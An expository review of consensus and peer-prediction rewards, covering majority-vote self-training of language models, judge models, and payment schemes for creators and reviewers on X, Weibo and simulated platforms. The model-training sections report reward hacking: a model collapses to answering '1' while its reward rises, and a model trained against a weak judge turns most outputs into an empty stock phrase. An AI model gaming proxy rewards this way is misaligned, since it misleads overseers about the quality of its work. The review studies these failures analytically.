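Whether a shared view is better depends on how independent the judges' mistakes are. Models that learned the same errors in training can repeat them even when they run separately. Chen and colleagues argue that separate runs make the judges' reports independent, given the truth, but one of their judges was the same Qwen model that wrote the answers, and another was built on a Qwen model.

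Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, do change the models. Three small models from different families answer a mathematics question in turn, each seeing the earlier answers, and the last answer serves as the group's conclusion. Each earlier answer gets a score r for how much it raises its own model's log-probability of that conclusion. The model then trains on its own answer, with the weight

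1 / (1 + exp(r/3))

An answer with a score of 3 gets a weight of 0.27, and one with −3 gets 0.73. Feng and colleagues explain that answers out of line with the group need more correction. But training a model on its own answer makes that answer more likely, so the formula most strongly reinforces the answers that agree least with the group. This is nearly the opposite of Qiu's reward, and it is unclear why any improvement occurs.

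The improvements were modest but fairly consistent. Accuracy rose by an average of 3.0, 2.2 and 4.3 percentage points on three sets of mathematics questions. On the easiest set, Qwen2.5-1.5B went from 85.8% to 90.2%, compared with 86.9% after training on the answers that won a majority vote. Gemma-2-2B reached 57.5% on the same set, about the same as the 57.3% it reached by training on its own answers without a peer score. The models trained on the test questions, though without the answers. The gains mostly levelled off within five passes through them.

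## Majority-vote rewards and errors that models share

With a majority-vote reward, the model answers the same question several times, and each answer earns one point if it matches the most frequent answer and nothing otherwise. This is output agreement with the model's own samples as the peers, and it needs no predictions, expert or second model. Training on this reward makes minority answers rarer, which has much the same effect as a human dissenter choosing to hide a finding, though the samples involve no such choice.

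### How voting can raise accuracy

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out what this reward does to a single question. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) Let p be the share of samples that give the majority answer, and let β measure how strongly training holds the model to its earlier behaviour. If training ran to completion on one fixed set of rewards, the share would become

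p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

With β = 1, a share of 60% becomes 80%, then 92%, then 97%. A real update moves the share only part of the way to the next value, but He and colleagues prove that the share still approaches 100% if the same answer keeps its majority and each update enlarges that majority. The formula doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct.

Accuracy can rise anyway, because voting removes random slips. Suppose a model that reviews posts has a preferred verdict on each post and gives it 90% of the time. If the preferred verdict is right on 78% of posts, the model's accuracy is

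0.78 × 0.9 + 0.22 × 0.1 = 72.4%

Once training makes the model always give its preferred verdict, its accuracy reaches 78%. On the other 22% of posts, it used to be right one time in ten and is now always wrong.

The gains can be much larger when a model starts out inconsistent. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of faulty reward signals. In one of those studies, majority-vote training raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a 2024 mathematics contest from 12.9% to 40.2%. When training began, only 37% of the majority answers were correct, but 92% of the individual rewards were correct. Suppose a model answers a question 64 times, always wrongly, and its most frequent answer appears five times. Majority voting wrongly rewards those five answers but correctly gives the other 59 nothing, so 92% of the rewards are right.

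That protection disappears when a task has only two possible answers, as reviewing posts does. If most samples call a false claim "supported", every wrong sample earns a point and every correct one earns nothing, so every reward is wrong.

Even in mathematics, training on majority answers usually gives only part of the improvement that training on correct answers would. In *RESTRAIN*, Yu, Su and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 14,000 problems and averaged its accuracy over six test sets. Training on majority answers raised the average from 38.0% to 42.2%, while training on correct answers raised it to 51.4%. Small majorities were much less likely to be correct than large ones. Their method therefore gives some credit to several answers, penalises all of them when too few agree on the most common one, and gives less weight to questions on which the original model was unsure. It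 raised the average to 51.0%.

### When the reward rises and accuracy falls

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems, once with rewards based on majority vote and once with rewards based on the correct answers. At first, the model trained with voting did as well or better on three contests. Later, its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. According to Gupta and Joshi, the share of rewards that were correct in this experiment fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 training steps.

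Tuning delayed the decline but didn't prevent it. When He and colleagues varied four settings for majority voting and for four rewards based on the model's own confidence, nearly every combination eventually got worse. The most stable settings lasted about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the problems. The team recommends such rewards mainly for small, specialised sets of questions, where it found that training didn't collapse.

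In *Don't Peek at the Answer*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model on 7,500 problems, and by the end it answered "1" to nearly everything. Its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, while its average reward, which included a bonus for a readable answer, rose from 1.354 to 1.996. The remaining accuracy came entirely from the problems whose correct answer is 1, about 2.4% of the total.

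This is the same uninformative equilibrium that lazy reviewers reach, but training produces it without any deliberate choice to be lazy. Ye and colleagues explain how this happens. The model's answer probabilities depend partly on parameters that it uses for every question. If "1" wins a few votes by luck, training adjusts those parameters and makes "1" more likely on every question, so it wins more votes. Once all the samples agree, training gets stuck there, as it can with BTS. Training also penalizes the model for each token that departs from its original behaviour, so changing a short final answer incurs a smaller penalty than changing a long chain of reasoning.

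Their remedy keeps the vote as the reward but stops it from directly adjusting the tokens of the final answer. Combined with extra comparisons between pairs of solutions, this kept training stable for ten passes through the data. The small model averaged 35.2% on nine benchmarks, compared with 32.6% for the best version trained by ordinary voting and 35.6% for the version trained on correct answers. Letting through a quarter of the usual adjustment was still safe, but half caused a gradual decline and three-quarters caused a rapid collapse. Under ordinary voting, a larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, avoided the immediate collapse but still declined later.

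Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule would also remove the incentive to say "1" every time, but it would still reward a wrong answer that the model gives repeatedly on one question but not on others. Gupta and Joshi similarly conclude that methods that stabilise training without outside information delay collapse but can't correct a consensus that is consistently wrong.

Average accuracy can also hide losses. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cover, three models together lost the ability to solve 21.6% of the problems and learned to solve only 0.7%, while their average accuracy stayed level or improved. This can happen when a model solves fewer problems but solves them more reliably.

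### Why an early lead becomes permanent

The formula from He and colleagues assumes that one answer leads from the start. When two answers are nearly tied, which one training reinforces depends on chance. Suppose a model calls a claim "supported" 52% of the time and "unsupported" otherwise. "Unsupported" wins the vote in 45% of groups of nine samples, and each win makes it more likely to win again.

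Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, calculate how often the trailing answer overtakes the leader. In their simplest case, training can adjust each answer's probability separately. The runner-up then wins with a probability close to

P(σY > g / √η)

where g is the logarithm of the ratio between the two answers' starting probabilities, η is the effective size of a training step, Y is a standard normal random variable, and σ measures the accumulated luck of the votes. If g / √η is half of σ, the runner-up wins 31% of the time. Making the steps a quarter as large doubles g / √η and cuts that figure to 16%. Smaller steps therefore protect the early leader, whether or not it is correct.

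In a real network, changing the probability of one answer also changes the probabilities of the others. As training makes the unpopular answers rarer, it can also lower the probability of whichever of the two leading answers shares more parameters with them, so the runner-up may be more likely to win from the start. Because the simple formula ignored this effect, it fit the results only when the assumed step size was 12 to 40 times too large.

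Hwang and colleagues therefore measured these links between answers before training and simulated the race. They tested the method on three models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, using 500 ten-option questions. Their forecasts of whether the initial leader would win had a Brier loss 0.057 to 0.084 lower than that of a statistical model fitted to the results afterwards. They counted a question as decided when one answer reached 95%. In the runs that continued for 300 steps, the winning answer did not change on any of the 1,792 decided questions.

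The experiments covered only single-letter answers with no written reasoning beforehand, so they don't establish that long solutions lock in the same way. The forecasts can identify questions whose outcome is still open, so that developers can use their labels on those questions. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which correct answers for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the developers chose the problems carefully, but not when they chose them at random.

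### When wrong votes do little harm

Training on majority votes can make the majority answers themselves more accurate. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which it raised the share of correct majority answers on a standard mathematics test from 66.4% to 85.2%. Majority answers could hardly improve if training only strengthened the answer that already led on each question, so something learned on one problem must have helped with others.

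Their explanation is that a model learns from a whole batch of questions at once. At practical batch sizes, a question's own reward accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. A wrong vote therefore barely affects the answer to its own question, and the harm depends on how the wrong votes in a batch add up. If 100 wrong votes each push the model one unit off course, the pushes combine to about 10 units (the square root of 100) when their directions are unrelated, and to 100 units when they all point the same way.

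Wilson and colleagues measured these directions on five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. After they corrected for random variation in which questions were in the batch, the update from voting pointed in the same direction as the update from correct answers, within the margin of error. In the first training batch of Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions, but the combined update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them.

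They also deliberately corrupted correct rewards. Reversing up to 30% of them at random did not change the direction of the update, although reversing 30% shrinks the expected update to 1 − 2 × 0.3, or 40% of its size. When they reversed the same fraction by a shared rule, choosing the longest correct solutions and the shortest wrong ones, the update lost its original direction. The update from a reward model, which can favour the same kind of answer on every question, also pointed measurably away from the direction that correct rewards give.

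The finding has limits that matter for long training runs. It concerns the direction of each update, and a model trained on correct answers still ended up with better majority answers on new questions. Wilson and colleagues also expect voting to fail when models hold common misconceptions, or when training repeats the same questions until small errors accumulate. A growing preference for "1" is the same error on every question, which may explain why voting ruins the model in Ye's experiment but looks harmless in Wilson and colleagues' measurements.

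Mistakes about online content are probably more like errors from a shared rule than random reversals. A model that trusts official-looking documents will mistake every competent forgery for a genuine document, and a larger batch of posts will only make that error more consistent.

### Whether other models make different mistakes

Samples from another developer's model may help break a false consensus, but they help less the more often the models make the same errors. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the votes of nine leading models, used as judges, carried about as much information as two independent votes.

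The standard formula for correlated votes shows what this implies. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the number of independent votes they are worth is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Nine judges are worth two votes when the correlation ρ is about 0.44. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1 / 0.44, or about 2.3 votes. In the running example, a single reviewer finds a false claim "supported" 30% of the time, a majority of three independent reviewers does so 22% of the time, and a majority of nine does so 10% of the time. A panel of nine models worth two votes would probably have an error rate closer to 30% or 22% than to 10%.

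Judges can also share crude weaknesses, such as approving answers that have no content. In another study that Gupta and Joshi review, judges assessed the correctness of answers that consisted only of a punctuation mark or a stock opening such as "Thought process:". On average, Llama-3-70B approved 80.6% of these empty answers, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8%, GPT-4o 14.6% and o1 6.0%. These are old models, and their rates differ so widely that the choice of judge matters a great deal. But when researchers trained a model against a judge with this weakness, 94% of its outputs turned into "Thought Process:", which a second judge with the same weakness would also have approved.

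Statistical corrections for correlated errors have had mixed results. In one study, a correction method beat simple majority voting on most benchmarks, but in another, correction recovered at most 11% of what the panel had lost to correlated errors. Neither study used the corrected votes to train a model.

Gorbett and Shirazi (2026), in *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, score each answer with a separate verifier model instead of a vote. The reward is the average log-probability that the verifier assigns to the answer's tokens. The method also works for open-ended writing because it doesn't require answers to match.

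They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with eight different verifiers and had two AI judges compare its answers with those of the untrained model. A verifier with random weights led to a win rate of 55.8%, which shows how much improvement a meaningless reward can produce. The rate was 63.0% when the model was its own verifier and 70.0% with the best verifier from another family, a Gemma model. The Gemma model was larger than any of the Qwen verifiers, so its greater ability may explain part of the advantage. But a larger Qwen verifier brought no further gain, which suggests that family matters too.

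Nobody checked the answers against the truth in this experiment, and the reward doesn't depend on whether they are true. Suppose the verifier gives a popular misconception a probability of 60% and the surprising correct answer 10%. For one-token answers, the reward is ln 0.6 = −0.51 for the misconception and ln 0.1 = −2.30 for the correct answer. This reward favours predictable answers, whereas Qiu's can be high for a surprising explanation. It therefore penalises the insider who knows about a forged document even more directly than output agreement does.

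### Letting a proof decide

In mathematics, a developer can use the vote to choose an answer and something more reliable to judge it. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *JURY-RL*, do this with Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Their system works in four stages:

1. The model answers a problem eight times, and the most frequent answer becomes the candidate.
2. Other software translates the problem and the candidate into a formal statement and searches for a proof.
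3. If Lean accepts a proof, the samples that gave the candidate earn a point and the others earn nothing.
4. If no proof turns up, the candidate's samples receive a small penalty, and the remaining answers gain or lose according to how common they are among themselves.

Checking only one candidate per problem reduces computation. The table gives average scores on nine benchmarks. In the "Proof, else vote" column, the system rewarded the majority answer whenever it found no proof.

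| Model | Untrained | Voting | Proof, else vote | Full method | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 24.0 | 32.6 | 28.3 | 35.4 | 35.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 28.0 | 30.9 | 30.6 | 31.9 | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.5 | 41.4 | 34.2 | 43.9 | 43.9 |

The full method performs about as well as training on correct answers, though it uses none. Falling back on the majority vote for unproved problems did worse than using the vote alone, and it reduced both Qwen models to zero on two contests. The majority is most likely to be wrong on unproved problems, so rewarding its answer there again reinforces shared errors. Giving no reward on those problems was safer, with averages of 33.5, 30.6 and 43.2.

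The proof check is imperfect. During training, 84.5% of the answers it accepted were correct, compared with 75.9% of those accepted by a language model acting as judge. Lean certifies that a proof establishes the formal statement, but the software may have translated the problem into that statement incorrectly. The check also missed 12% of correct answers, while the language model missed 4%. The training results suggest that the benefit of accepting fewer wrong answers outweighed missing more correct ones.

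Weaker checks can also help if they only adjust the weights in the vote. In a study that Gupta and Joshi describe, only 25% to 39% of the answers accepted by a verifier that used software tools were correct. Giving the accepted answers extra weight still beat plain voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Discarding every answer the verifier rejected made results worse.

Posts rarely contain claims that can be formally proved. Lean could confirm that a post's percentages follow from its figures, but not that the figures are genuine. To find out whether the school grant in the Philippine videos existed, someone would have to ask the agency that supposedly offered it.

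## Paying human creators for truthful content

A platform could pay someone to contact the agency, but that person would be a reviewer, and the platform would still have to decide what to pay the videos' creator. Peer prediction can set a reviewer's pay directly because several people can examine the same post and the platform can compare their answers. Creators choose what to claim, and usually nobody else has answered the same question independently. Basing creators' pay on how well they match others who cover the same event would reward them for repeating one another. So a creator's pay has to depend on what reviewers find.

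### What a platform would have to build

Suppose a platform keeps paying by the view but holds back the money for each post. It picks three reviewers at random, hides the author's name from them and asks whether they find the post's main claim "supported". The creator gets the money if at least two say yes. The platform pays the reviewers separately, using a multi-task mechanism such as Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule plus a few random checks.

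With the running example's probabilities, three honest reviewers approve a true claim 89.6% of the time and a false one 21.6% of the time. A post whose views are worth $100 therefore earns its author an average of $89.60 if it is true and $21.60 if it is false. A false version would need more than four times as many views to earn as much as a true one. Under X's current rule, if one false post in ten gets a note, 12% more views would be enough.

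The creator now profits from anything that persuades reviewers, so the scheme still rewards approval, though the approval comes from people who are paid to examine the claim. If invented footnotes raise each reviewer's chance of finding a false claim "supported" from 30% to 50%, the creator's expected pay rises from $21.60 to $50. Stronger incentives for honest reviewing don't prevent this, because the reviewers are honestly reporting that the evidence looks good.

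Reviewing is also expensive. If each reviewer costs ten cents per post, three reviewers cost 30 cents. The average paid account on Facebook earned about $185 last year, or 51 cents a post if it posted daily, so reviews would use up 59% of its earnings. A medical claim could cost far more to review, because each reviewer might need an hour to check it. The platform would have to concentrate on posts that earn a lot. It would also have to review a random sample of the rest, so that creators couldn't avoid review by spreading a falsehood over many posts that each earn little.

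A platform can wait for reviews before paying creators. X pays every two weeks, and the median Community Note appears about 18 hours after the post. Two weeks would also give reviewers time to judge enough posts in common for a multi-task mechanism to compare their judgments. But the median tweet gets half its views in about 80 minutes, and creators with sponsors profit from views even if the platform withholds its own payment. To remove that incentive, the platform would have to limit a post's reach until the reviews came in, which would also slow the spread of true posts.

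### How Community Notes chooses a note

No large platform runs such a scheme. The closest system on X is Community Notes, where volunteers' ratings determine which corrections appear. Contributors to Meta's Community Notes likewise rate each note "helpful" or "not helpful", and Meta uses the ratings to decide whether to publish it.

X's algorithm doesn't simply count votes. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) studies the four quantities it estimates: each note's helpfulness and bias, and each rater's friendliness and bias. In simplified form, the algorithm predicts a rating as

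average rating + rater's friendliness + note's helpfulness + (rater's bias × note's bias)

The last term is positive when the rater and the note lean the same way and negative when they lean opposite ways. It accounts for the votes a note gets from its own side, and what remains counts as helpfulness.

Suppose 90 raters belong to one political camp and 10 to another, and all are equally generous in their ratings. One note pleases 95% of the larger camp and 5% of the smaller, and a second pleases 75% of each camp.

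| | Larger camp | Smaller camp | All votes | Midpoint of the two camps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First note | 95% | 5% | 86% | 50% |
| Second note | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

A plain vote favours the first note. The algorithm, known as a bridging algorithm, attributes much of that note's support to bias and rates the second note as more helpful, roughly in line with the last column.

Bridging scores the notes and doesn't pay raters in a way that makes honesty their best choice, so it isn't peer prediction. A rater who votes down a correct note about their own party loses no money. New contributors on X have had to earn the right to write notes by giving ratings that match the notes' eventual status, but that is closer to output agreement. Raters from both camps can also agree on something false.

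In simulations where all 2,000 raters judged all 2,000 notes, the algorithm withheld only 1.3% of the helpful ones. Larger simulations, with 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters, varied how friendly, polarised and loyal to their own side the raters were, and the algorithm withheld more than 40% of helpful notes in every condition. Because the raters were simulated, these figures don't estimate X's actual error rates, but they suggest that the algorithm needs many ratings from both camps.

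The same requirement makes manipulation easier, because the fewer raters one side has, the more each of their votes counts. In the table above, suppose five hostile accounts pose as members of the smaller camp and reject the second note. Overall support falls only from 75% to 71%, but the smaller camp's support falls to 50% and the midpoint to 62.5%. X lets approved AI programs find eligible posts and propose notes, which speeds up the writing but doesn't supply the missing ratings.

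### When a note costs the author money

In October 2023, Elon Musk announced that X would stop paying creators advertising revenue for posts corrected by Community Notes (Hetzner, 2023, *Elon Musk threatens to demonetize X creators who spread verifiable falsehoods*). The program that replaced revenue sharing in September 2026 keeps this rule. It is unclear from X's description of the program whether a note also cancels earnings from views before it appeared.

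X has also added a penalty that doesn't require anyone to establish whether a claim is true. Since March 2026, a creator who posts an AI-generated video of an armed conflict without disclosing that it is AI-generated loses payments for 90 days, or permanently after another violation. This is easier to enforce than a rule about truth, but it doesn't cover falsehoods made without AI.

Linking notes to money can change what volunteers think they are deciding. In a November 2024 note preserved by Birdwatch Archive (2024), one contributor wrote that the note was "needed for demonetization". A month earlier, on another page of the archive, a different contributor wrote that the post's author might have made an honest mistake and that a note "may be a bit unfair" because notes stop a post from earning revenue. The first contributor wanted to punish and the second to be lenient, but neither addressed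 whether the post was true. Two comments are too few to show how common this is, but the incentive applies to anyone who wants to hurt a rival or protect a friend.

### Paying for corrections on Weibo

Weibo pays users for writing corrections, which it calls annotations. Its own reviewers, rather than other users, decide which to approve. Since 7 May 2025, an approved annotation has earned between 5 and 50 yuan (roughly $0.70 to $7), depending on how misleading the post is, how far it has spread, and how timely and useful the correction is. Only the first approved annotation on a post earns money, and each account can be paid for at most three a day. If the misleading post earned advertising revenue and did harm, Weibo can transfer all of that revenue to the user who corrected it.

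*When Platforms Pay Users to Correct Misinformation* compares the 90 days after the scheme began with a forecast based on the 90 days before. The table gives daily averages, with quality measured on a five-point scale.

| | Before | After | Forecast without payment | Difference from forecast (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active contributors | 12.4 | 37.7 | 22.1 | +71% (+35% to +118%) |
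| New contributors | 6.2 | 16.7 | 10.0 | +68% (+21% to +143%) |
| Annotations | 17.0 | 76.6 | 32.0 | +140% (+85% to +220%) |
| Quality | 3.27 | 3.52 | 3.52 | 0.00 (−0.24 to +0.24) |
| Displayed annotations | 2.3 | 5.5 | 6.6 | −17% (−38% to +19%) |

Payment brought in many more contributors, each contributor wrote more, and quality didn't fall. But the number of annotations displayed didn't clearly exceed the forecast, and the share displayed fell from about 14% to 7%. Engagement per annotation was equivalent to roughly 3 likes, comments and reposts, far below the forecast of 14. However, the forecast assumed that engagement would keep rising. Engagement was only about 5 before the scheme, so the actual decline was much smaller than the shortfall against the forecast.

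The study has other limits. It had no control group, and the surge in contributors weakened within the 90 days. It used a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to rate quality. It found annotations through public tags and recorded only whether each was displayed when the data was collected, not whether it had been displayed earlier. Weibo said it was receiving about 200 annotations a day when the scheme began, but the study found 17 a day in the preceding months, so the study may have captured less than a tenth of the total.

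Interviews with 15 contributors help explain why more corrections didn't lead to more visible ones. One said that annotating a post took three to five times as long as writing an ordinary post, and compared submitting an annotation to "buying a lottery ticket". Others also found reviewers' decisions hard to predict, and often not clearly explained. Contributors whose corrections became prominent faced abuse. On average, 9.0% of comments on the annotations with the least engagement were toxic, compared with 62.9% on those with the most.

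Weibo pays bounties for corrections. Someone who checks a post and finds nothing wrong earns nothing, and someone who discredits a profitable post may receive its revenue. Peer prediction assumes that reviewers don't care which verdict wins, so a platform that used it would have to pay as much for finding a post sound as for finding it false, and stop transferring revenue. Weibo can use bounties because its own staff check every correction. The study is good evidence that small payments attract people to this work, but no evidence that peers could replace the staff.

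### Trust buttons

A platform could also change the social rewards that creators receive. In *Changing the incentive structure of social media platforms* (2023), Globig, Holtz and Sharot added "trust" and "distrust" buttons to a simulated platform. In the first experiment, 106 people reacted to 100 news posts, half of them false. They clicked "trust" on true posts 9.9 percentage points more often than on false ones, compared with a difference of 6.0 points for "like". They clicked "distrust" on false posts 15.6 points more often than on true ones, compared with 3.4 points for "dislike".

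New participants then chose which posts to share and saw how many people had reacted. They thought the reactions were live, but the counts came from the first experiment. Among 288 people who saw at most one kind of reaction, those who saw trusts or distrusts shared true posts 18 points more often than false ones. The gap was about 8 points for those who saw likes or dislikes and for those who saw no feedback. In a third experiment, 391 people judged 40 posts that Republicans and Democrats had trusted about equally, and some participants saw both kinds of reaction. The last two columns below are calculated from the published averages.

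| Feedback | Posts shared | Gap between true and false | True posts shared | False posts shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.9% | 0.8 points | 26.3% | 25.5% |
| Likes and dislikes | 30.4% | 4.2 points | 32.5% | 28.3% |
| Trusts and distrusts | 36.2% | 10.1 points | 41.3% | 31.2% |

Trust feedback made sharing more accurate, but in this experiment people shared more of everything, including falsehoods. In the second experiment, however, people shared 22% of the false posts when they saw trusts and 29% when they saw likes, by the same calculation. Globig and colleagues replicated their main results with new participants. They present the buttons as a way to reduce misinformation without reducing engagement, but if the buttons also increased sharing on a real platform, more falsehoods could circulate even as the average post became more reliable.

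*From likes to trusts* (Ceylan and Wood, 2026) reports similar results from another team's simulations of Facebook. People gave trusts to accurate posts more often than to inaccurate ones, even when the accurate posts went against their politics. Those who received trusts shared more accurate posts, including dull ones, and the effect was larger after 80 posts than after 16. In that last comparison, the trusts rewarded accurate posts, so it tested whether people learn from a reliable signal, not whether a real crowd would provide one. The article draws on an unpublished manuscript, and *Evaluation of a study from "Sharing of misinformation is habitual"* (Handley-Miner and Metskas, 2025) raised concerns about related work by the same team, which disputes how serious those concerns are.

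No major platform had adopted a trust button when Ceylan and Wood wrote, and their experiments gave nobody a reason to abuse one. If trusts determined pay, creators would ask followers for them as they now ask for likes. Followers would lose nothing by agreeing, because nobody scores the people who press the button. *The Misleading count* tested a related idea, which is to display how many people consider a post misleading. In an exploratory analysis, readers were less likely to share false posts with higher counts. Both the absolute count and its ratio to the number of likes seemed to matter. If so, hostile groups with enough accounts could suppress a true post even if most readers liked it.

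### Bonds and juries

In *A New Incentive Model For Content Trust* (2025), Barbosa, Kirshner and colleagues propose letting creators back their claims with a deposit of money, called a "veracity bond". Anyone who disputes a claim deposits the same amount and presents evidence, and a randomly drawn jury with an odd number of members decides by majority vote. The loser's bond goes partly to the winner and partly to the jurors. If nobody challenges the claim successfully within a set period, the creator gets the bond back. Bonded posts would also get more prominence, which might attract honest creators but would let rich ones buy reach.

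Suppose a fifth of the losing bond goes to the jury. A winning challenger then gains 80 cents for every dollar risked, so challenging is profitable on average only if the chance of winning exceeds 56%. In the running example, a reader who finds a claim "unsupported" would win before an honest 15-person jury only about 45% of the time, and so would lose money on average by challenging. Two readers who both found it "unsupported" and pooled their findings would win about 72% of the time. The bond therefore discourages both casual objections and justified ones from people with only a little evidence.

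Barbosa and colleagues prove that a group of colluding jurors is unlikely to control a large jury. If p is the share of colluders in the pool and n the size of the jury, the chance that they form a majority is at most

exp(−2n(1/2 − p)²)

With 20% colluders and 15 jurors, this gives an upper limit of 7% on the chance that colluders hold a majority, and the actual chance is about 0.4%. But the proof covers only the colluders' votes, and honest jurors also make mistakes. If honest jurors find a false claim "supported" 30% of the time, a randomly drawn juror votes for it with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.44, and the jury upholds it 32% of the time.

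When most jurors are likely to make the same mistake, a larger jury is more likely to reach the wrong verdict. If a forged document convinces 80% of honest jurors, a 15-person jury upholds it 99.6% of the time, and an insider who challenges it will almost certainly lose the bond. Jurors must also write an assessment and post a deposit, which they forfeit if most of the randomly chosen viewers who review their work judge it poor. The deposit encourages effort, but it also rewards jurors for being convincing. Barbosa and colleagues present the design as exploratory and haven't tried it with real creators.

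*Mechanism Design for Generative Engine* (Xu, Guo and Xiong, 2026) proposes a much faster reward for a different setting, in which websites compete for citations in AI-written search answers. When a site rewrites a page to attract citations, a language model counts the facts that the rewrite makes more prominent and the original supports. The page gets credit for each, up to a limit, and loses credit for suspicious rewriting patterns. In the paper's example, a headphone seller earns credit for stating the battery life but none for adding "industry-leading". On a combined measure of answer quality and protection from manipulation, the method beat the best alternative by 12.1 percentage points on average. But it checks a page only against its own earlier text, so a false battery life in the original earns the same credit as a true one.

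### Claims that peers can't settle

A scoop can be true before reviewers can confirm it. Suppose only 30% of reviewers rate a true scoop "supported", the same share as for a false claim, because only the author has the documents. The reviewers aren't at fault, since the scoop does lack public support. But with three reviewers and $100 worth of views, its author earns $21.60 on average, while the author of a true claim that reviewers can check as usual earns $89.60, so creators would earn more by repeating established news.

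The platform could pay the rest of the money once the scoop is confirmed. If confirmation is certain but takes a year, and the author values that later money at 45 cents on the dollar, the scoop is worth about $57 to the author today. If the platform also pays people who have left, so that only the wait reduces the value, the scoop is worth about $92. This removes most of the penalty for scoops that are eventually confirmed, but not for those that never are, including stories that depend on sources who must stay anonymous.

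No later evidence will confirm a value judgment, such as a post's claim that a tax is unfair. Suppose reviewers mark every post from their own party "supported" and every post from the other party "unsupported". Half of the posts come from each party, but 60% of the reviewers belong to one of them. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, reviewers in the larger party average 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 per post, more than the 0.08 that honest reviewers earn in the running example. Those in the smaller party average −0.1. The mechanism therefore pays the majority for being partisan and gives the minority a reason to mark posts the way the majority does.

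Comparing reviewers only with members of the other party doesn't solve this, because a reviewer who expects partisan answers from the other side would earn the most by giving those same answers. A platform would do better to have reviewers judge only what a post says about facts such as the tax's rate or who pays it, and leave the opinion out of the creator's truth score. Somebody must then separate the factual claims from the opinion, and creators will have a reason to phrase doubtful claims as opinions.

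Satire contains statements that are literally false, though its readers know they aren't meant as facts. Honest reviewers would mark them "unsupported", and the satirist would lose the payment. The platform could first ask reviewers whether an ordinary reader would take the post as a factual claim, and exempt it if most say no. Reviewers are well placed to answer this because they are readers themselves, and their reactions are evidence of how others will read the post. The exemption should apply only to the version they saw, because a joke from a known comedy account may look like news once someone copies it without the name. A satire label alone shouldn't be enough to earn the exemption, since hoaxers would use it too.

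A community that shares a false belief is a harder problem, because its reviewers can all make the same mistake even when they are careful and honest. Suppose members judge a popular false claim "supported" 80% of the time, while outsiders do so 10% of the time.

| Panel of three | How often it approves the false claim |
|---|---|
| Three members | 89.6% |
| Two members, one outsider | 67.2% |
| One member, two outsiders | 15.4% |
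| Three outsiders | 2.8% |

Whoever chooses the panel largely decides whether the creator gets paid. Members of the community will probably regard a panel of outsiders as biased, and on another topic the members may be right. Bridging has the opposite weakness, because X usually won't display a correct note unless it has support from within the community. The post can then keep earning money unless X withholds payment for another reason, such as its own judgment that the post is misleading. A checker with better evidence could resolve the dispute, but only if the platform selected that post for checking.
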